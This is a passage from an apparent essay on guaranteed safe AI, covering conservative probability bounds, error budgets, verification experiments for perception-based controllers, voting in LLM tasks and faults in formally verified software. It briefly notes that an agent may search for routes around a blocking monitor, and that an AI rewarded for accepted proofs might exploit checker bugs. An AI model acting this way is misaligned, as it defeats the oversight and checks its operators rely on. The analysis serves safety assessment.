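Littlewood and Povyakalo return to the problem of linked beliefs in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby describe one result of this later work as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The rule doesn't require the beliefs to be independent, but it doesn't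 cover the remaining 15% of doubt.

A neural network paired with a small, verified monitor has the same structure as the reactor's two channels. The proof about the monitor is evidence that it is perfect but does not establish perfection, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for thoroughly analysed software.

The multiplication also assumes that A's failures are independent of B's flaws. Unlike a reactor, which does not search for demands that its protection system will miss, an agent that tries another route whenever a monitor blocks it may find any flaw the monitor has. The probability that the agent does something unsafe, given a flawed monitor, could then be close to 1, so the bound is p_B alone, which is 10⁻² rather than 10⁻⁵ with the figures above.

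Adding a backup that can also trigger a shutdown makes missed emergencies rarer, but the false alarms from the two channels add up. False alarms matter little for a reactor that can restart the next day. They matter more for a robot that is helping someone dress and stops with the person's arm halfway into a sleeve.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

The formula from Ord and colleagues for flawed arguments applies to certificates too. Suppose a certificate gives 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1% chance of harm. The total is

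10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁵,

ten thousand times the certified figure.

The more steps an argument has, the more places it can go wrong. Ord and colleagues examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of a catastrophe from an exotic form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. A corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year, so the flaw had not concealed a danger, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

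*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point for courts, citing a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider.

Ord and colleagues reply that almost any alternative to an estimate close to zero is higher, when faced with the objection that doubt about an argument could equally mean the risk is lower than calculated. They also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take such estimates at face value, an estimate of 10⁻⁹ that they would revise to 10⁻⁶ would still become about 10⁻⁷.

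A further argument for the same conclusion can reduce the risk if it is independent of the original. If the example above included an independent argument with a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both arguments fail would be 10⁻⁵, and the probability of harm would be about 10⁻⁷. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider combines three claims in this way: that black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would keep an electric charge, and that if the first two claims were wrong, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

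Arguments are backups for one another, and like other backups, they protect less when a single cause can make several of them fail. For example, several independent proof checkers protect against a bug in any one of them, but not against an error in the world model they share.

### Dividing an error budget

An error budget sets the total permitted probability of harm and gives each stage a share. Littlewood and Rushby show how the familiar aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour can arise. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures, then a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour on each of those 100 failures allows, on average, one catastrophe in the life of the fleet.

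The stages don't need equal shares of the error budget. Showing that a stage fails with probability below ε takes about 3/ε trials, by the rule for trials without a failure. If a trial of stage i costs cᵢ, testing is cheapest for a fixed total error budget when each stage's share is proportional to √cᵢ. Suppose a camera test costs £1, a dressing trial with a volunteer costs £100, and the error budget for both stages is 1.1%. Equal shares of 0.55% would cost about £55,000 to test, while giving the camera 0.1% and the dressing stage 1% would cost £33,000.

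For the four terms of the simplest end-to-end bound, the sizes usually differ so much that the choice is easier. Suppose the certified probability of a violation is 10⁻⁹, and the probabilities of failure are 10⁻⁶ for the verifier, 0.1% for the world model and 1% for the specification. The total is 1.1%. Making one term ten times smaller has these effects:

| Term reduced tenfold | New total |
| --- | --- |
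| Certified probability of a violation | 1.10% |
| Verifier | 1.10% |
| World model | 1.01% |
| Specification | 0.20% |

Effort should therefore go to the largest term that anyone can reduce. Researchers may be tempted to work on smaller terms because tightening a proof or rewriting a verifier produces visible progress, whereas the 1% for the specification is a judgement that may not change much after months of work.

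The sum also assumes that every stage failure causes harm, so engineers can lower the total by making failures less likely to cause harm. If weaker motors ensure that only one specification failure in ten leads to an injury, the specification's term falls from 1% to 0.1% and the total falls to 0.2%. Making the specification ten times more reliable would have the same effect.

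## Experiments that compute a guarantee for a whole system

Dividing an error budget requires a number for every stage. A few research groups have measured such numbers for small simulated systems, calculated a final bound from them, and compared that bound with the system's behavior. In several of these experiments, the calculation that links the stages loosened the bound more than the errors in the stages did.

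### How a reachable set widens

Reachability analysis computes the set of states a system could be in after one step, after two steps, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe through the last step computed. For a machine that steers by camera, the analysis starts each step with the current set of positions, adds the camera's possible error, computes every action the controller could output, and applies the dynamics to get the next set.

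Suppose a cart is within 1 metre of its target, its camera is accurate to 0.1 metres, and its controller moves it back by half the measured distance. After one step the cart is within 0.55 metres, and after ten it is within about 0.1. If the verifier stores the range of positions (1 metre either way) and the range of moves (0.55 metres either way) separately, it loses the fact that a cart on the right moves left. Adding the ranges then gives a much looser bound of 1.55 metres after one step and 63 metres after ten.

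Verification tools reduce this problem with Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The polynomial preserves the link between position and move, but the interval still tends to grow, and camera errors add new uncertainty at every step.

### Perception errors that depend on position

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines reachability analysis with measured bounds on perception error. It assumes that the dynamics and the controller are known exactly, so the only unknown is how far the neural network's estimate is from the truth.

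Geng and colleagues use conformal prediction to compute error bounds from calibration runs. They divide the state space into regions and score each run by its largest error in each region. If seven regions equally share a 5% failure allowance, 139 runs are enough for a finite bound in each. Splitting the allowance equally among 90 steps would take at least 1,799 runs, more than the 1,500 they used for calibration. Regions also suit perception errors, since a camera may be unreliable in one place and accurate everywhere else. A search algorithm chooses the region boundaries to keep the error bounds small where the system spends most of its time, especially early in a run.

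The first test was Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images over 90 steps. With seven regions, the reachable set was never wider than 0.115 on a track 1.8 units long, compared with 0.177 for the best earlier method, which varies the error bound over time. The total width over all steps fell by 21%, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48, because a reachable set that overlaps several regions splits into branches that the verifier must follow separately. With only two regions, the sets were wider than with any version of the earlier method.

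The perception bounds were meant to hold for the whole run in at least 95% of runs, and they did so in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs, so they were almost exactly as loose as intended. That comparison does not measure how much wider the reachable sets are than the real spread of the car's positions. The calibration images also had the same blur as the test images, so the experiment did not test the guarantee under new conditions.

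The second system was a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner, over 50 steps or five seconds. The controller always steers fully left or fully right. Whenever the reachable set includes both possibilities, the calculation branches, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. Geng and colleagues limit it by merging similar branches into one larger set, which saves time but adds states the car could never reach:

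| Maximum branches | Total area of reachable sets | Guaranteed distance from the walls | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 3.89 m² | 9.0 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 3.06 m² | 19.9 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 2.61 m² | 21.0 cm | 109 hours |
| 500 | 2.45 m² | 21.0 cm | 336 hours |

The car, its sensor and its controller are the same in every row. In the first row, merging alone reduces the guaranteed clearance by 12 centimetres. Allowing more than 100 branches doesn't improve the clearance, because the car passes closest to the wall just after the corner, before there are many branches. The gain from regions was smaller here than in Mountain Car. The best earlier result guaranteed 20.0 centimetres, and the total area barely changed.

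This guarantee is useful for one corner but not for extended driving on a track. If each five-second run has a 5% failure allowance, the union bound becomes vacuous after 20 runs, or 100 seconds. An hour contains 720 runs, so keeping the total failure bound below 1% for that long would take about 72,000 calibration runs, even with a single region. The car would also have to begin each run within the starting area that the proof covers.

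### A guarantee of 58% for a system that never failed

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) compute a probability of success instead of a set of positions. They divide the state space into tiles, measure how often the perception system gives each estimate in each tile, and turn the counts into intervals. They then use PRISM to find the worst case over all the probabilities in those intervals. Finally, they collect data from the place where the system will operate and estimate the probability that the intervals still fit.

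In their main test, a simulated agent with a noisy estimate of a waypoint's position must come within 2 units of it in 100 steps without hitting a barricade. The verifier guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs. In simulation the agent always succeeded, and the 99% confidence interval for its success rate started at 99.5%. The certified upper bound on the failure probability was therefore 42%, while the real probability was probably below 0.5%, at least 80 times smaller.

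Much of this gap comes from the tiles. The model covered everything the real system did, but only about a fifth of the transitions it allowed out of a typical state were real. The worst-case calculation can use the other four fifths at each of 100 steps. The tiles also discard information in the same way as the careless calculation for the cart, because after each step the verifier records only which tile the agent is in, not where in the tile it is.

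In a separate test, Peper and colleagues varied the width of the tiles in the verifier's grid. The guaranteed success rate was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide, 6.7% at 0.8, 69.5% at 0.75 and 99.98% at 0.5. One likely reason the widest tiles did poorly is that the agent moves at most 0.7 units per step, so it can take a step without leaving its tile. A verifier that no longer has the agent's exact position must allow for this happening repeatedly. These figures are hard to reconcile with another part of the paper, which gives 69% for tiles 0.5 wide when the agent starts from the corner. Still, they show that changing only the verifier's grid can take a bound from nearly vacuous to nearly perfect.

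The third step gave between 65% and 78% confidence that the model fitted an unchanged environment. If an operator counts a misfit as a failure, as in the simplest end-to-end bound, the certified failure probability rises from 42% to between 64% and 76%.

When Peper and colleagues added a large bias to the agent's estimates, this confidence fell to zero in all ten cases. Those cases were easy to recognise because the agent's success rate had fallen to 50% or less. The researchers counted an environment as changed only if the agent's success rate was clearly outside the certified range of 58% to 100%, and left out smaller changes they could not classify. An agent whose success rate had dropped from 100% to 70% would still have been inside the range, so a loose certificate also makes it harder to tell when it has stopped applying.

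The confidence figure is the median over all tiles, so the model may fit up to half of them less well, including the tiles next to a barricade. Peper and colleagues' theorem covers the minimum, but they chose the median because tiles with little data made the minimum unhelpfully low.

They also applied the method to Mountain Car and obtained a guarantee of 99.91% for reaching the goal within 200 steps. In both starting states they report, the car is already close to the goal and moving at or near top speed, so it needs only about three or four steps. Geng and colleagues' sets cover a whole climb from the bottom of the valley, though for a different controller and different image noise.

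### When a perception contract fails

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use a contract while the system is running. Their car follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane, using two neural networks to estimate distances from camera images. The contract maps each estimate to a set of states that could have produced it, and the car acts as though the most dangerous state in that set were the true one. If the set always contains the true state, and an action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one, a theorem guarantees that the car never crashes or leaves its lane.

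Miao and colleagues tested 54 simulated scenarios, which combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the neural networks, it was safe in 9, all in clear weather. The correction kept those 9 safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe, adding an average of 2.8% to the driving time in those 33. In the remaining 12, the contract had failed at some point, so the theorem did not apply.

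On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If the misses were independent, the chance of no misses in 100 observations would be about 0.01%, and a certificate that needed the contract to hold every time would be vacuous. Yet the car drove safely in 42 of the 54 scenarios, so most misses probably did no harm, either because the set was only slightly wrong or because the controller recovered at the next step.

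With the same neural networks and the same correction, 9 of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, 3 with another and none with the third. The third controller may have tolerated contract failures better, or it may have kept the car out of situations that caused them. In either case, nobody could have predicted the result from the accuracy of perception alone. The overall failure rate of 22% is not an estimate for ordinary roads, because five of the six kinds of weather were chosen to be difficult.

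### A planner built on learned models

The systems so far had known dynamics. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) also learn the world model. Their agent crosses a building whose rooms contain moving adversaries. It starts with a map of how the rooms connect but no model of what happens inside them.

The method first uses reinforcement learning to train one policy for each direction in which the agent might leave a room and, at the same time, a small model of the room. A verifier then uses the model to compute how likely each policy is to get the agent out safely. Finally, a planner treats each room as a single step that succeeds with that probability and finds the best route over the map. The size of the planner's calculation depends on the map, not on what is inside the rooms.

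The final bound depends on the transition loss L, the same average model error that Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez used in 2021. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average gap between predicted and real values is at most 99L. The measured limits on L ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 in a grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 in rooms from the video game Doom. The bound on the gap is therefore between 32 and 77, which is vacuous because no value can exceed 1. A bound of 0.1 would need L to be about 0.001, over 300 times smaller than the lowest measured limit.

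The measured loss may overstate the model's error. Delgrange and colleagues estimate L by averaging the probabilities the model gave to the outcomes that occurred, then subtracting that average from 1. Even a perfect model of a fair coin has a measured loss of 0.5, because it gives each outcome a probability of one half. The estimate is a valid upper limit on L, but it can be far too high in rooms where adversaries move at random. A tighter estimate would improve the certificate without changing the agent or the model.

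Joining the rooms loosens the bound further. Each policy was trained with one mix of starting positions, but the planner may send the agent into the room with a different mix. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives an explicit factor for this difference. The factor is the largest ratio between the two probabilities of starting in any one position, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and 100 states, it is about 14,000. The 2025 version states only that some constant exists.

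Simulations give a better idea of how accurate the learned models were. In this table, reaching the goal after n steps counts as 0.99ⁿ, so a slow success has a low value:

| Environment | Runs that reached the goal | Predicted value | Observed value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
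| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 2.7% | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 |
| Doom, 8 rooms, 8 adversaries | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 8 rooms, 20 adversaries | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The Doom predictions are close, so a vacuous bound doesn't imply a bad model. The grid predictions are too high by factors of about 2 to 760. In the second row, the agent usually reached the goal, but successful runs must have taken more than 400 steps on average, much longer than the model predicted. The planner used these predictions to choose its routes, which favours rooms that look easier in the model than they are. The bound would have allowed both the good predictions and the bad ones, so an operator could not have used it to tell them apart.

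### Proofs about a network's own computation

A guarantee can also cover a neural network by itself, without a model of the outside world. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small networks, built like language models, that were trained to read a few numbers and output the largest. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's weights carry out its task. The paper's idea is that someone who understands the mechanism should be able to write a shorter proof.

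The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input, which gives the exact figure. When each input is four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16.8 million inputs. Each extra number multiplies the work by 64, so this method is infeasible for any realistic network.

A shorter proof uses the networks' mechanism, which is to give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most. The proof can therefore group inputs by a few facts, such as which number is largest, and check only the worst case in each group. This takes far fewer calculations but gives a looser bound when the worst case in a group is much worse than the typical one. Even shorter proofs replace the network's weight matrices with simple approximations and add a bound on each approximation's error.

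Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the network's mechanism gave stronger bounds. A designer can thus measure how well someone has understood a network by how strong a bound they can prove with a short proof.

The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors", the paper's term for the following problem. After the researchers had described the main pattern in each matrix, the remainder looked like random noise. Each remainder was small, but the network multiplies several matrices together, and a proof that uses only the size of each remainder has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. As a rough illustration, 32 random errors of equal size usually add up to about 6 times one error, because most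 of them cancel. The worst case is 32 times one error, which is about 6 times the usual total. If a proof overestimates the error by that factor at each of four successive multiplications, its bound is about 1,000 times too loose. The bound might therefore be useless even if the noise barely affects the network's answers.

This is the same difficulty as with reachable sets. The cart's verifier did not preserve the link between position and movement, and a proof about noisy matrices has no such link to use. Large models have many more layers in which such losses can build up.

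*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a kind of layer that the first networks lacked, in which each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. They studied a network that adds numbers as on a clock face and found that this layer approximates an integral, with each unit contributing one thin rectangle. They used that description to compute a useful bound without checking every input. This required a detailed explanation of one very small network, and nobody has an explanation of that quality for a commercial language model.

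### A million steps without an error

These methods all accept the error at each step and try to limit its effects. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) instead used voting to reduce the error at each step. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

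The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and had each call handle a single move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a written strategy for the puzzle, and returned the next move and the resulting position. They discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model had become confused. For each move, they repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

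The benefit of voting follows from a short argument. Let p be the probability that one answer is correct, and suppose that all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead, and swap every vote. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. The odds that the vote picks the correct answer are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. For p = 99.8%:

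| Lead required (k) | Chance of error at one move | Chance of completing 1,048,575 moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no voting) | 0.2% | about 10⁻⁹¹² |
| 2 | 0.0004% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.0000008% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 0.0000000016% | 99.998% |

The chain's probability of success is still (1 − ε)ⁿ, but voting with a required lead of k = 3 makes ε about 250,000 times smaller and takes roughly three times as many calls. Each increase of one in k makes the error about 500 times smaller, so the number of calls needed per move grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

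This works only if the steps are small. If a single call had to produce 1,000 moves, it would be entirely correct only about 14% of the time at the same error rate. Correct answers might still win the vote, because the wrong ones would differ from one another, but most calls would be wasted. Small steps also make votes easy to compare, because each answer is one move and one position. Two correct paragraphs of advice may have no words in common, so checking whether they agree would require another method.

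The table also assumes that errors at a given move are independent from one vote to the next. Suppose the model has a blind spot at one position and gives the same wrong answer there 60% of the time. The correct answer then wins the vote only 23% of the time at k = 3 and 2% of the time at k = 10, so more voting makes the result worse. One such position in a million would hardly change the average error rate, and a test on a random sample of moves would almost certainly miss it. The successful run is good evidence that this puzzle contained no serious blind spot for this model, but much weaker evidence about a task whose steps vary more.

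Voting also depends on being able to get several answers before acting on any of them. A dressing robot can compute its next movement ten times before it moves, but it can't take back a pull on the sleeve. The ten answers would also share any error in the camera image.

In open-ended work, someone first has to decide what the steps are. Meyerson and colleagues supplied a correct strategy, and their votes checked only whether the model followed it. If a strategy has a 1% chance of being wrong, voting on the individual steps cannot raise the chance of success above 99%. The other experiments had a similar advantage, because their designers knew in advance that failure meant touching a wall, hitting a barricade, losing to an adversary or giving the wrong number. They could measure a gap between the certified and the observed failure rate because a simulator or an exact calculation supplied the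 right answer. An operator who deploys a system among people has no such reference for harms that nobody has listed, so the size of the gap is unknown.

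## Verified systems in use and the judgement of experts

Engineers have used software with machine-checked proofs for more than 15 years, and testers have tried hard to break it. Like a guarantee-based AI system, such software has a specification, a verifier and a model of its surroundings, so engineers can trace each fault to the part responsible. Its surroundings are much simpler than a care home, because they consist of an operating system, a network and a disk, all built to written standards.

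### Where verified software has failed

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when machines crash and messages go missing. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, ran it with a misbehaving network and disk, and found 16 faults:

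| Location | Faults | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |
| Layer connecting the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | A server applies the same update twice |
| Specification | 2 | A program that repeats a customer's request can pass |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption can make the tool accept an incorrect program |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol faults. Mature systems without proofs have many such faults, so finding none is strong evidence that the proofs worked.

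Most of the 11 faults in the connecting layer came from false assumptions about the systems' environment. The algorithms in Chapar assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. When an old update arrived a second time, the server wrote it over newer data. Verdi's recovery code assumed that every entry in its log on disk was complete. If a crash interrupted a write, the server crashed again each time it restarted and read the partial entry. In the terms used for AI guarantees, these are errors in the world model. Wider probability intervals would not have helped, because the assumptions left out the harmful events.

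One of the 11 was in code that a tool generated from Verdi's proved source. A function ran out of memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof covered the function's answer but not the memory needed to compute it.

The faults in the specifications had not yet caused wrong results, but they would have let an incorrect program pass verification. IronFleet's servers recognise repeated requests and carry them out only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include the feature. In Chapar, a check on a photo-sharing program tested a condition that was always true at that point, so it could never fail.

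Fonseca and colleagues suggest breaking a program on purpose to see whether the verifier rejects it. This reveals features that programmers built but forgot to specify, though it can't reveal a harm that neither the program nor the specification addresses.

The counts do not give a probability of failure, because some of the conditions that trigger faults, such as a duplicated message, may be common and others, such as a backlog of 500,000 requests, very rare. The three systems were also research prototypes, and the study did not cover faults in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with software that engineers checked by other methods for the same money. The study does not make that comparison,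 but it does show where to look for the remaining faults. The specification, connecting code and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, and IronFleet, which had the least unproved code, had no faults in its connecting layer. The researchers' testing toolkit detects 13 of the 16 faults, but they designed it with those faults in mind, so it may do worse on new ones.

Many commercial systems use Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. They have a formal specification of the design but no proof about the code. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, concludes that a formal specification prevents a great many bugs, but that the finished system is only as sound as the programmers' assumptions.

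A more direct comparison exists for compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random programs and translated each one with several compilers. If the translated programs gave different results, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, also produced some wrong translations, but the errors came from a part the proof did not cover. By early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which they found no wrong translations, despite using about six years of processor time.

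Yang and colleagues also found an error in CompCert's formal description of the processor. The description left out a 16-bit limit, so for programs with very large stack frames, CompCert produced instructions containing a number too big to fit. The next tool in the chain rejected these instructions, so the error did no damage.

### Proofs written by AI

Proofs like CompCert's required too much work for all but a few engineers until AI systems began to write them. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover the compiled code that the processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They average about 1.5 million lines per library, so nobody will read them. Confidence in them has to come from the program that checks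 them and from the statements they prove, and proving a security property doesn't establish that a library computes the right answer.

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, recorded the errors in a project of this kind. Over five weeks, Hickey directed a group of AI agents that wrote mathematical proofs, a compiler and a processor design, with Lean checking every proof. No person reviewed the proofs. In two weeks of July 2026, the agents and the proof checker caught 255 errors, about 18 a day. The errors included conclusions broader than the measurements behind them, outdated citations and formal statements that did not mean what was intended.

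Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. This is weaker evidence than the zero in the distributed systems study, because a proof entered the record only if Lean's kernel accepted it. If the kernel had accepted a false proof, the log would have listed it as correct. The kernel fault behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture became known in the same month. Hickey also concludes that the errors are in the statements and designs, but classified only the first 78 by hand and makes no claim about which kind is most common.

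To make statements easier to review, the agents restate each one in simpler terms, and Lean checks that the proved statement implies the simpler one. Someone who reads only the simpler version and understands it correctly may underestimate what the agents proved but will not overestimate it. For example, a proof that a gripper stays 7 centimetres from a face implies the simpler claim that it never touches the face. People must still judge whether avoiding the face is enough to keep the person safe.

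The processor also shows how the strength of evidence can vary within one system. In the design submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit, came from designs that Lean had checked. Agents wrote the rest as ordinary hardware code. Tools outside Lean checked that the final circuit matched that code. The three checkers in this chain gave conflicting results twice before the agents reconciled them. No physical chip exists yet. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, so less experienced people might not get the same results.

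### Errors of the verifier

The checking program is the last component that has to be trusted, and its errors are the easiest to reduce. One such error can occur when value iteration stops long before it reaches the right answer. Suppose that at each step a robot causes harm with probability 10⁻⁷, finishes safely with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise tries again. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the probability of eventual harm is 50%. Value iteration starts from an estimate of 0, and its first update raises this to 10⁻⁷. If the program is set to stop once an update changes the estimate by less than 10⁻⁶, it stops after this first update and reports a risk of 10⁻⁷.

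Haddad and Monmege analysed this problem and proposed a remedy in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (2018). A second estimate starts at 1 and moves down while the first moves up from 0. The true probability always lies between them, and the program stops only when they are close together. In the example, narrowing the gap to one in a million takes about 69 million updates, so a correct answer can require a lot of computation.

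The upper estimate can also get stuck if the system can circle forever among a group of states, because each state's estimate of 1 keeps the others at 1. Haddad and Monmege avoid this by first merging each such group into a single state. Kohlen and colleagues added careful rounding, so the remaining numerical error is a known gap that an engineer can add to the certified probability.

Rounding causes a different problem in programs that verify neural networks. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In standard double precision, 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. A verifier that treats a network's arithmetic as exact therefore proves something about a slightly different network from the one that runs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point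 Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found small changes to images that made a network give the wrong answer, although a verifier had certified that no change of that size could.

A verifier that treats floating-point numbers as exact can still reach a valid conclusion if its proof leaves enough margin for rounding error. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, overstates the problem by saying that treating them as exact makes a verifier's conclusions completely irrelevant. Suppose a network adds 1,000 numbers whose absolute values total 100, in the single precision that many networks use. Rounding can shift the sum by at most about 0.006. If the verifier proved that the sum stays at least 0.1 below a danger threshold, the conclusion still holds, though it might not if the proof had left no margin.

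Verifiers can also produce certificates that a much simpler program checks. Suppose a verifier has to show that x + 2y never exceeds 10. After a long search, it proves that x is at most 4 and y is at most 3, and finds that adding the first limit to twice the second gives the result. The checker only has to confirm the two limits and the sum 4 + 6 = 10, using exact fractions. If a bug in the search produces an invalid certificate, the checker rejects it, so the bug can't lead to a false theorem.

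Certificates for neural networks can become very long. If a unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, a proof may have to treat the two cases separately. With 50 such units there could be 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Checking with exact fractions also doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network, so the proof still needs a margin for that.

For an ordinary mathematical proof, one in a million is a reasonable judgement of the probability that several independent checkers all accept a false result. If two checkers each had a one in a thousand chance of accepting a false proof, and their bugs were unrelated, the joint probability would be one in a million. But nobody has measured these rates, and the false Collatz disproof got past two checkers with unrelated bugs. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might find such combinations of bugs more often than chance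 would suggest.

Anyone can recheck a certificate, so after developers fix a bug in a checker, they can run every old certificate through the corrected version. The verifier's share of the earlier error budget was also one in a million, and reducing it further barely changed the total.

### The dispute over world models

Critics of guaranteed safe AI focus on the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. Dickson's example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the code would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson estimates that about 50% of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of that risk. Perfect software would then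 reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the three-part design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has not solved the safety problem but only "moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on listing possible threats and examining each one directly.

Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on guaranteed safe AI, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model has to be sound but does not have to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. It also does not need complete measurements of the starting state, since it can allow for every state consistent with the measurements. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety relies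 on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed safe AI makes them explicit.

The record of verified software supports the critics' view that verification moves the problem into assumptions about a system's surroundings. Most of the faults in the three distributed systems came from such assumptions, as did the fault with CompCert's oversized number. But the proofs were still useful, because they removed the errors from the most complicated code and left much less for people to inspect and test. It is less clear that a care home would benefit in the same way, because nobody has a list of what can happen to a resident like the one a network protocol's written standard provides for messages.

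Ammann is right that soundness is enough, as the results on sets of probabilities show. Chapar needed only a vaguer and more cautious assumption, that the network may lose or repeat any message, which its developers could have found in the description of UDP. But a sound model has to allow for every harmful event, so someone must know what those events are. One of Ammann's examples does not meet the standard either. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beat most human players, but Ammann acknowledges that the simulation has no certified limit on its error.

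Dickson also says that advocates promise failure rates of 0%. Ammann answers that a proof can establish an upper limit on a probability, such as a 1% chance of overheating. This answers the objection as stated, but the limit has to be low enough to be useful. Dickson points out that a 1% chance of a DNA synthesiser producing a dangerous pathogen would be little comfort. For harms that severe, the model's error would have to be far below 1%, and confirming an error that small by testing takes an enormous number of trials.

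DNA synthesis also shows how a designer can avoid a difficult world model by choosing a narrower specification. Proving that a sequence is safe for humans would require predicting its effects on the body, which Hatfield-Dodds estimates would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Proving that a machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens only requires verifying a comparison. The guarantee doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, so the uncertainty has moved from the world model to the specification.

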